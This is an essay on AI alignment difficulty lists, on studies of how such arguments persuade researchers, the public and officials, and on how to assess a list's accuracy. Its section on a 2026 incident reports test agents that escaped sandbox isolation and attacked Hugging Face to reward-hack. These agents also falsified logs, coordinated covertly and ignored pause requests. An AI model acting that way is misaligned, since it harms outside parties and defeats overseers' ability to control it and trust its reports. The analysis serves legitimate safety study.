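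A mathematical result can also serve two groups. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about an agent that cares about several independent features of the world but can optimise only some of them. Under mild assumptions, optimising those eventually sacrifices the others and makes things arbitrarily bad for the agent, which is a standard worry in AI safety. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the features could instead belong to different people, which would make the same proof an argument for including everyone a system affects. Some in the audience questioned how well the proof applies to real systems, where the features may not be independent.

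A shared term causes trouble when people define it differently and a decision depends on the difference. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives the example of "control", which can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for AGI. A funder who offers money for "control" research could receive applications for two very different kinds of work. The same agenda ranks a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness among its priorities.

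A taxonomy wouldn't remove every disagreement, because some are about values. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three ideals called "alignment" and argues that the shared name makes moral disagreements look technical. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a different complaint from an engineering perspective, that AI researchers confuse safety with a system doing what its designers intended, even though such a system can still be dangerous.

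### The community behind the terms

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the people who use this vocabulary in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They began the research at Princeton in 2022 and examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started by looking at the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. In a separate study, they asked people what working on alignment involves.

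They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good), the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. At the Stanford workshop, Ahmed described the community's "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims". Members read many of the same books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and build quickly on one another's forum posts, which don't go through peer review. The Alignment Forum limits contributions to people whom its moderators consider experts, so it partly takes the place of a journal.

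Ahmed saw advantages in this too. She argued that the overlaps helped the field grow and spread information, and suggested that researchers on fairness and accountability could learn from its community building. But people who share a vocabulary may also share its mistakes, and outsiders who could correct them may find the discussion hard to join. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives a small reason for concern. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%.

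Every technical field needs terms of art, and nobody would want surgeons or lawyers to define each term whenever they used it. Ahmed and her colleagues chose to describe one community in depth rather than explore parallel ones, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed or uses more jargon than other fields. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in AI ethics also collaborate mostly with one another.

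But a term of art saves time only if the people using it can say what it means. In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI used "sharp left turn" for a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its alignment. When members of DeepMind's team discussed the scenario, they found they had interpreted it differently. They rewrote it as three claims: that capabilities will improve in a rapid jump, that alignment techniques will then stop working, and that people won't be able to intervene effectively. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

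## Persuading people outside the field

A shared vocabulary is of little use with people who don't yet think there is a problem to discuss. To persuade them, a list of difficulties has to change what a sceptical or uninformed reader believes or does. Someone can explain instrumental convergence perfectly and still think it is nonsense, and people often enjoy an essay without changing their opinions.

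Measuring persuasion requires each person's opinion before and after reading, and a comparison group that reads something else. The effect of the list is then

(change among its readers) − (change in the comparison group).

The comparison group shows how much people's answers change for other reasons, such as forgetting what they said the first time. Few tests of messages about AI risk include one, and no published test appears to have used a full difficulty list as the message. The evidence therefore comes from essays, talks and single arguments, and it differs a lot between machine learning researchers, the public and officials.

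### Why *AGI Ruin* is a list

Yudkowsky says in the preamble to *AGI Ruin* that he tried several times to write a well-organised case and failed. He explains that people have different ideas about why humanity would survive AGI, so they want different points answered first, and some are loudly upset if he starts with another one.

Suppose readers are split evenly among ten common objections, and each reader cares about only one. An essay that answers three objections can satisfy at most 30% of readers. A list that answers all ten could satisfy everyone, but each reader would have to find their objection among nine others.

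In item -2, Yudkowsky answers people who thought he was demanding perfect or provable alignment. He says he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His choice of words is also partly meant to persuade. In item 2 he writes "high cognitive power" because he thinks people hear "smart" and "intelligent" as words for status, and so imagine a superintelligence as someone with an extra degree rather than as a danger.

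This format suits readers who already have objections, but uninformed readers first need to know what the worry is. In April 2023 Rob Bensinger of MIRI listed ten basic reasons for his own pessimism. He had been citing *AGI Ruin* to explain his views, but he found it long and thought it emphasised open technical problems over the basics.

Bensinger starts with why general intelligence would be so powerful. He also argues for instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky expects readers to know already. Bensinger argues that if someone picked at random from all the plans that would achieve some enormously ambitious technological goal, carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone, because humans are both a resource and a possible threat. His later points cover how soon AGI might arrive, complex software's poor safety record, and how few people were taking the problem seriously.

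Bensinger's list is probably the better one for a newcomer, since it explains why the technical problems matter before describing them. But readers still have to take a lot on trust. Bensinger says he won't try to argue for his timelines beyond pointing to recent progress, and a machine learning researcher would want to know why a trained model should resemble a randomly chosen plan.

### What machine learning researchers like to read

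In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 randomly chosen authors from three major machine learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on three questions.

| Question | Highest rated | Next | Lowest rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did you like it? | Jacob Steinhardt | Vael Gates | Joe Carlsmith |
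| How much do you agree with it? | Jacob Steinhardt | Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Vael Gates and Stuart Russell, at about the same level | Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith |
| How informative was it? | Jacob Steinhardt | Vael Gates | Joe Carlsmith |

The researchers gave their highest average ratings for liking to Steinhardt's series of posts, at 5.7, and Gates's talk, at 5.4. A commenter calculated that a gap that size would arise by chance about 29% of the time if readers really liked the two equally, so the order of the two is uncertain. It is clearer that the researchers preferred technical pieces, usually by other machine learning researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. *Concrete Problems*, which left out superintelligence, would presumably have suited them.

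None of the three questions was about whether anyone changed their mind, so an excellent essay on an unrelated subject might have received the highest ratings. Steinhardt's series, *More Is Different for AI*, barely mentions alignment and is mainly about how larger AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways. Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps the most direct about existential risk, so researchers may have given them low ratings because they disliked the conclusion, however well it was presented.

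Steinhardt's theme is still relevant, because someone who accepts that larger systems behave in new ways has accepted much of the idea behind context change problems. They may be easier to persuade of the rest later, or they may go back to work and never think about it again. The ratings can't show which happens.

The design has other weaknesses. Everyone received the readings in the same order, with Carlsmith straight after Steinhardt, and the readings carried their authors' names. Gates helped organise the study and wrote one of the most popular pieces. Researchers could show the same essay under different names to separate the effect of the writing from that of the writer's reputation.

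Gates had better evidence of persuasion from conversations. In early 2022 Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about arguments for AI risk, and followed up five to six months later. In the follow-up, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported and have no comparison group, and a lasting effect needn't mean more concern. But asking people what they did measures persuasion more directly than asking what they liked. Some of those who didn't want to work on alignment said they would need to see examples in current systems first.

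### A survey with four readings

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured beliefs before and after reading. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part, a response rate of about 10%. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Each participant rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read one of four texts at random and rated the statements again:

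- Stuart Russell, author of a leading AI textbook, on why alignment is a problem
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that focuses on other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- an article from *WIRED* about blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison

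Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant effect. Even the emotional scenario and the ordinary news article drew similar responses. Participants rated Russell's piece the most plausible and convincing, which is further evidence that readers can approve of a text without changing their views much.

The survey was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and answers to the nine statements typically varied by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Comparing only the final answers of two groups that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about one point. Comparing each person's two answers is more sensitive, but could still easily miss the effect of a text that moved a few readers by half a point. Each reading also took less than five minutes, so the result is little evidence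 about the effect of a long list or a course.

Field's other main finding, on terminology, is that only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better. The abstract gives this figure as the share who "had heard of" it, which doesn't match the body of the paper. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. For comparison, 47% knew the alignment problem fairly well or better.

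People who knew alignment terms were less likely to dismiss the risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

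That might be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and they were better informed and more concerned than the rest. A small group like this can by itself produce a correlation between knowing the terms and being concerned. For example, say 20 of 100 ordinary researchers know a term, and 40% of both those who know it and those who don't think AIs will just be tools. If 10 safety researchers who all know the term and reject the view join the sample, the share who hold the view falls to about 27% among those who know the term and stays at 40% among the rest.

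| | Think AIs will just be tools | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the term | 8 | 30 | 27% |
| Don't know the term | 32 | 80 | 40% |

These invented figures are close to Field's, even though teaching an ordinary researcher the term would change nothing in this example. The real correlations were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Its correlation with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks was only 0.09, partly because 77% of the experts held that view.

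A teacher could test Field's suggestion directly by explaining instrumental convergence to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers, and something equally interesting to the other half.

### Whether more arguments help

Psychologists have studied for decades how the number of arguments in a message affects persuasion. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo describe two routes by which a message can change people's minds. On the central route, people think about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they lack the motivation or ability to do so and use a shortcut, like a student who hasn't studied and avoids answer "c" because it has already come up twice.

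In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo gave students a message arguing that everyone should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. It contained three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. Some students thought the exam might apply to them, while others thought it would be introduced long after they had left.

| | Going from 3 to 9 strong arguments | Going from 3 to 9 weak arguments |
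|---|---|---|
| Exam might affect the reader | More agreement | Less agreement |
| Exam wouldn't affect the reader | More agreement | More agreement |

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explain the second row by a rule of thumb that people use. They treat length as a sign of strength because they have noticed that good cases tend to be long.

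Other experiments make that rule look less dependable. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, compared six arguments with two and found nearly the reverse. Six arguments persuaded readers more than two if they expected to discuss the topic later, but the number made no difference to uninvolved readers, who responded to how likeable the writer was. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes another comparison of nine arguments with three, this time of moderate quality, in which the number had no significant overall effect.

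Difficulty lists usually mix stronger and weaker items. A later experiment with the exam topic found that weak arguments can reduce the effect of strong ones, which makes sense if readers average the arguments rather than adding them up. If three arguments each have a strength of 8 and a fourth has a strength of 2, the total rises from 24 to 26 but the average falls from 8 to 6.5. An expert who reads all of *AGI Ruin* and rejects four items might therefore end up less convinced than one who reads only the best ten.

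The problem with applying this to alignment is that Petty and Cacioppo identify a strong argument by the favourable thoughts it produces in readers, as *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) discusses. "Strong" arguments persuade careful readers partly because the experimenters chose them for that, and such an argument can still be wrong.

Advertising research suggests a much lower limit. Shu and Carlson (2014), in *When three charms but four alarms*, argue that three positive claims work best when the audience knows that someone is trying to persuade it. According to Marketing Week's *For product claims, three is the magic number*, they showed 296 people adverts for a cereal, a shampoo, a restaurant, an ice cream parlour and a politician, with between one and six claims each. Liking peaked at three. Carlson explains in CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm* that when people notice an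 attempt to persuade them, they become sceptical and discount all of the claims. Priceonomics describes another test, in which readers got the claims from either the packaging or an objective source such as *Consumer Reports*. The peak at three appeared only when the source had a motive to persuade.

Each shampoo claim is a single adjective, though, and readers expect an argument about extinction to take longer. The effect also depends on how people read. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced it only among people who weren't forming mental images of the product. This evidence suggests that extra items may count against a list when readers see the author as a campaigner, but may not when they see the author as a neutral expert. It would be a mistake to cut every difficulty list to three items on this basis.

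### The public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closest to testing the items of a list one at a time. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. It then showed each person one of eleven arguments and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3%.

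One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. This suggests many of them were not judging how well an argument supported its conclusion. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", but the control makes it more informative than many neater studies.

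The poll's first round printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. *AGI Ruin* also raises objections, but it answers them. Nobody has checked whether answering counterarguments would undo their effect, although a commenter on the poll suggested trying it.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included expert estimates such as a 5% chance of extinction. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so the same commenter thought many of them might have found the experts' figure reassuring.

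Longer contact with an argument may persuade people more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered prepared counterarguments for 35 minutes and audience questions for another 13. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median moved by only one range. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

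| Knowledge of the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as the others did. They might have heard the arguments before or known better replies. The last row is based on two people, and everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. There was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the study. It is decent evidence that a talk can move interested newcomers, but not that it would move sceptics who chose not to attend.

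Noah Wilson reports a small pilot in which 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the AI Impacts result, since it is easier to feel more concerned than to raise a numerical estimate.

Campaigners usually care more about action than about estimates. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

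Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and policy organisations, conclude that campaigners shouldn't lead with extinction. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any in their own lives. The test supports the ranking, but it can't show that messages about extinction fail. Such a message could lose every comparison and still be worth using, for example if it would move 20% of people to act and a message about jobs would move 30%.

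Events may also have changed the ranking. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who used dials to record their reactions to a script. In the first round, in July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which most participants hadn't heard about. Catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible to participants.

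Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and the second script differed in other ways. For example, it included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The result still fits the idea that people engage more easily with a danger that has a precedent, whether or not the precedent is strong evidence.

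In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives in both rounds preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Advocates of these policies may therefore not need to convince the public of any item on a difficulty list.

### Officials

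Trippenbach and colleagues want to persuade the public mainly to influence officials. They argue that when voters don't consider an issue important, institutions and well-connected groups decide the outcome, which currently favours the technology industry. Public concern about jobs and children would create demand for action on AI.

This could well work for AI policy in general, but officials who respond to worries about jobs may pass laws about jobs. Retraining programmes, for example, do nothing about a model that deceives its developers. Campaigners could reduce this problem by asking for measures that help with several risks, as government testing might. Some officials would still need to understand the alignment problem well enough to say what to test for.

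The International AI Safety Report 2026 addresses officials directly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes what current AI systems can do before it turns to what might go wrong, and it sorts eight risks into three groups:

- Malicious use: criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
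- Malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control
- Systemic risks: effects on jobs and on human autonomy

The report is more a taxonomy of risks than a list of difficulties. It discusses alignment mainly under loss of control, and acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Because it avoids recommending particular policies, governments that disagree about regulation can accept its description of the evidence, and an official can cite it without appearing to side with campaigners. If Shu and Carlson are right about motives, the absence of policy recommendations should also make readers more tolerant of a long list.

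The 2026 report presents loss of control beside fraud and job losses, which makes it look like a normal responsibility of government. In *AGI Ruin*, by contrast, nearly every item supports the claim that everyone will die. But an official can read the 2026 report, act on the seven other risks and leave loss of control for later, perhaps assuming that companies will fix it when they need to. Answering that assumption takes the kind of argument found on a difficulty list, which explains why the problem might stay hidden during testing and why the solution might take years.

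## What it means for a list to be accurate

The simplest meaning of accuracy is that every item on a list is true. An official deciding what to test for needs more than that, and so does a student choosing a research topic. A difficulty list can meet or fail five standards:

1. Truth: each item describes a problem that really will arise under the conditions the author gives.
2. Coverage: the list contains a large share of the real difficulties.
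3. Independence: the items are separate problems.
4. Emphasis: the order of the items, or the space the author gives them, matches their importance.
5. Currency: the author keeps the list up to date.

A list of true items can still mislead. Suppose a surveyor reports five faults in a house: damp in the kitchen, damp in the hall, a stained bedroom ceiling, a missing roof tile and unsafe wiring. All five are real, but rain coming in where the tile is missing causes the first three. The wiring comes last, although it is the only fault on the list that could kill somebody. The surveyor also missed the sinking foundations. By the time a buyer reads the report, the owner has replaced the wiring. A buyer who relied on the report might redecorate three rooms, hire an electrician unnecessarily and eventually lose the house because the foundations were never repaired.

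### Why the number of items says little about risk

Yudkowsky restates several items in *AGI Ruin*. Item 18 is about reward signals that an AI can corrupt, and item 19 is a more general form of it. Item 7 rules out a "pivotal weak act", and he describes the checkable plan that item 30 rules out as another form of that act. Restating a problem can help readers understand it, but it makes the list longer without adding a new danger.

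As an illustration, suppose a list has ten items and each has a 20% chance of going unsolved.

| What the ten items are | Calculation | Chance that at least one goes unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate problems | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ | 89% |
| Two problems, each restated several times | 1 − 0.8² | 36% |
| One problem in ten wordings | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |

The first row also assumes that each problem's chance of being solved is independent of whether the others are solved. But several problems can go unsolved for the same reason, such as a lack of time. Suppose researchers are equally likely to have plenty of time or very little, and each problem has a 5% chance of going unsolved in the first case and a 35% chance in the second. Each problem's overall chance of going unsolved is still 20%, but the chance that at least one goes unsolved falls from 89% to 69%.

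The risk also depends on how the problems combine. If any one unsolved problem is enough for disaster, the table gives the risk. If disaster requires all ten separate problems to go unsolved, the risk is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Most real cases are somewhere in between, because a model's tendency to cheat may lead to disaster only if there is also a gap in its monitoring. Without an explanation of how the items combine, even a long list gives readers very little information about the total risk.

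Suppose developers have solved eight of the ten problems on a list, and either of the other two could cause a disaster if it goes unsolved. If each of those two independently has a 20% chance of going unsolved, the system is 64% safe, not 80%. If developers already know that one of them will go unsolved, the system is unsafe even though the other eight are solved.

### Estimating what a list leaves out

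Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of the number of problems that no one has thought of. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that one author lists 12 problems, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second author found half of the first author's problems. If she found half of all the problems there are, her 10 imply a total of

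12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so four of the 20 are missing. Together they cover 80% of the problems, although separately they cover only 60% and 50%.

The formula assumes that each author worked alone. But authors read one another, which adds to the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the second author took two of the six shared problems from the first author's list, then without them she would have had 8 problems, 4 of them shared, and the estimate would be 12 × 8 / 4 = 24. Eight problems would then be missing instead of four. Even authors who have never met tend to notice the same conspicuous problems, which also lowers the estimate. The estimate can be too high if authors describe the same problem in such different words that nobody counts it as shared.

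*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives a rough comparison of two real lists. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, says that an ARC report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly 20 technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and that about half of the ten are also in *AGI Ruin*. With these figures, the formula gives 20 × 10 / 5 = 40 difficulties, of which the two documents contain 25.

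That figure is very unreliable as a count. Christiano wrote his ten examples from memory, "about half" could easily mean four or six, and ARC's report covers only one part of alignment. He and Yudkowsky had also been arguing with each other for years. But the figure suggests that readers shouldn't treat either document as complete. One of Christiano's examples is that an AI that understands the world already has a good model of people, and may use it to predict what a person would answer, including their mistakes, instead of giving the true answer.

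### Emphasis and age

Christiano thinks the difficulties missing from Yudkowsky's list are, if anything, more important than the shared ones, because they matter more to realistic plans. He thinks Yudkowsky's view of what is important mostly reflects Yudkowsky's own interests. It is hard to say who is right, because researchers learn how much a problem mattered only when they solve it or fail to.

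The numbering in *AGI Ruin* does little to show which problems matter most. Yudkowsky says that practically all of the real danger comes from item 3, the need to succeed on the first critical try. Yet it has one number, as does item 8, on how an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He also says in item 3 that no authority can tell people which problems are the key ones.

Some parts of a list also go out of date faster than others. In 2022 Yudkowsky repeatedly used Facebook AI Research as his example of a laboratory that would destroy the world if a more careful one held back, and GPT-3 as his example of an opaque model. Both examples are dated, but the arguments still work with any careless competitor and any opaque model. Forecasts about what AI systems will do are harder to keep current because somebody has to compare them with events.

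### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to.

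METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

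The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained a flag, so they looked for ways around that check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. Either way, the attack was reward hacking. It was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check.

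This evidence is unusually good for an incident inside a company, but it has limits. METR's three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. They also admit they considered whether harsh findings would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR didn't check OpenAI's account of how it trained the models.

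The incident fits the 2016 forecast well. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They thought this could explain why so few people had studied the problem, and they expected it to become more important. The famous example about a decade ago was an agent in a boat-racing game that kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI says most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, but that they have become more complex as models have become more capable. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, complex cheating became more common and the training then reinforced it.

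Amodei and colleagues therefore got the problem and its direction right. But they didn't say when the problem would appear or at what level of capability, so a decade without it would hardly have counted against them.

The incident also provides a way to check the lists' coverage that doesn't depend on who has read whom. OpenAI identifies four patterns of misalignment behind it: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Only reward hacking is among the five concrete problems. The last two patterns need several agents, and the 2016 examples mostly involve one robot. Yudkowsky does discuss AIs that coordinate, in items 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, so the two lists together cover perhaps half the patterns. Four patterns from one incident are a tiny sample, and OpenAI chose how to divide them up.

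Listing the problem didn't prevent the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments, and failed to act on them. One OpenAI team saw activity on an earlier message board in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the board was. They accidentally wiped it during repairs and restarted the tests, and the agents built another within days.

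The attack also surprised people who had thought about such risks for years. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, titled her Planned Obsolescence account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Someone can expect reward hacking in general without expecting 700 agents to misunderstand how a test is scored and, as a result, break into another company together.

### How items from 2016 and 2022 stand in late 2026

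Reward hacking is the clearest case of a problem that has appeared as forecast, but scalable oversight is another. METR's investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour only with the benefit of hindsight.

Distributional shift has appeared in a form that few people would have predicted from the example of a cleaning robot. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to work together on some tasks, and they kept doing so on tasks they were supposed to do alone. Safe exploration problems have also taken a new form. In 2016 the worry was that a robot might try putting a wet mop in a socket, but in May 2026 an agent gained access to the internet during training.

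Part of the side-effects problem has faded. Amodei and colleagues worried that a designer would have to list every kind of "vase" a robot mustn't break, because the robot wouldn't know that vases matter. In July 2026 the agents often knew they were overstepping. METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and one agent whose reasoning OpenAI published called it "arguably unauthorized". Getting a model to recognise a boundary is now much easier than getting it to stop there. Ordinary side effects also still happen. In early July the agents unintentionally put a shared service out of action by using it heavily.

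Item 33 of *AGI Ruin* also looks weaker than it did. Yudkowsky wrote there that an AI's thoughts are utterly alien and very unlikely to translate well into human thinking. METR's investigators learned a great deal from the agents' written reasoning. Most of it was clipped but readable English, although they could not understand some passages. A defender could answer that a model's written reasoning may leave out much of what drives its behaviour. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than item 33.

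Deception has appeared early enough for people to study it. The agents researched how to falsify or delete records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small successful falsifications. This supports item 31, the warning about relying on visible behaviour. It doesn't settle whether item 13 is correct, because nobody knows how many problems have yet to appear.

Item 35 is a mixed case. Yudkowsky argued that people can't safely play AIs off against one another once the AIs can reason about each other's code. Christiano replied that this wouldn't matter much at first, because early systems would have to judge one another by their behaviour, as people do. In 2026 the agents cooperated by leaving messages, which fits Christiano's account of the mechanism. They also interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. But nobody had assigned them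 to monitor one another, so the incident doesn't show whether an AI given that job would collude with the AIs it was monitoring.

Several items cannot yet be tested, including what an AI does when it correctly believes that it could kill and replace its programmers (item 14) and how a group of superintelligences would treat humanity (item 34).

### What would count against an item

Evidence should be able to count against an item on the list. An item loses support if systems reach the capability level its author named, the conditions for the problem are present, and a search that should have found the problem finds nothing. It also loses support if a simple fix keeps working as models improve. But if developers solve a problem because somebody warned them about it, its absence doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

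| Item | Standing in late 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (2016) | Observed in training and in tests | More capable models cheat less, even when cheating would pay and they expect nobody to notice |
| Scalable oversight (2016) | Observed | Cheap checks catch known faults as reliably in difficult work as in easy work |
| Sharp capability gains break many safeguards at once (15) | Not clearly observed | Capabilities jump several times and the safeguards fail one at a time or not at all |
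| Fixes from toy settings fail later (14) | Untested in superintelligence | Fixes made in weak models keep working through many much stronger generations |
| AIs coordinate against checks on them (35) | Coordination observed, but not through reasoning about code | Capable AIs reliably report one another, even when they could gain by staying silent |

How much a negative result matters depends on whether the test could have found the problem. Suppose a researcher gives an item a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is true, the tests so far had a 60% chance of revealing it. If they have found nothing, the probability drops to

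(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

If the author says that the problem will appear only in a superintelligence, the tests had no chance of revealing it and the probability stays at 50%. Christiano complains that many of Yudkowsky's predictions only start to apply at some later point, which makes his record impossible to assess. An untestable item can still be true, but its author shouldn't get credit as if it had survived testing. A partial remedy, shown in the fourth row of the table, is to find a weaker version of the prediction that people can check from one generation of models to the next.

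Incident reports could supply much of the evidence if investigators asked the right questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether it emerged suddenly. A sudden change would somewhat support item 15. OpenAI describes a slow rise in cheating over a training run, which counts slightly against it.

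### Christiano's objections

The DeepMind ratings showed that researchers can accept some items and reject others. Christiano lists 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and 27 disagreements. He agrees, for example, that training an AI to earn a reward doesn't generally produce an AI that wants the reward, which is close to item 16. But he put the chance of people losing control of the future in this way at about 20%, while Yudkowsky thinks everyone will almost certainly die. Christiano gives little argument for most of the disagreements, but several are specific enough to assess.

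On item 13, which concerns how many problems will appear late, Christiano argues that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the number of problems hidden behind it barely affects the chance of survival. His reasoning is that everybody dies if researchers fail to solve deception, regardless of how many other problems there are, whereas solving it lets them see the remaining problems and work on those. This is a good reply to the claim that late problems are hopeless. It is less convincing if developers wrongly think they have solved deception, or if they have too little time to deal with the other problems one after another.

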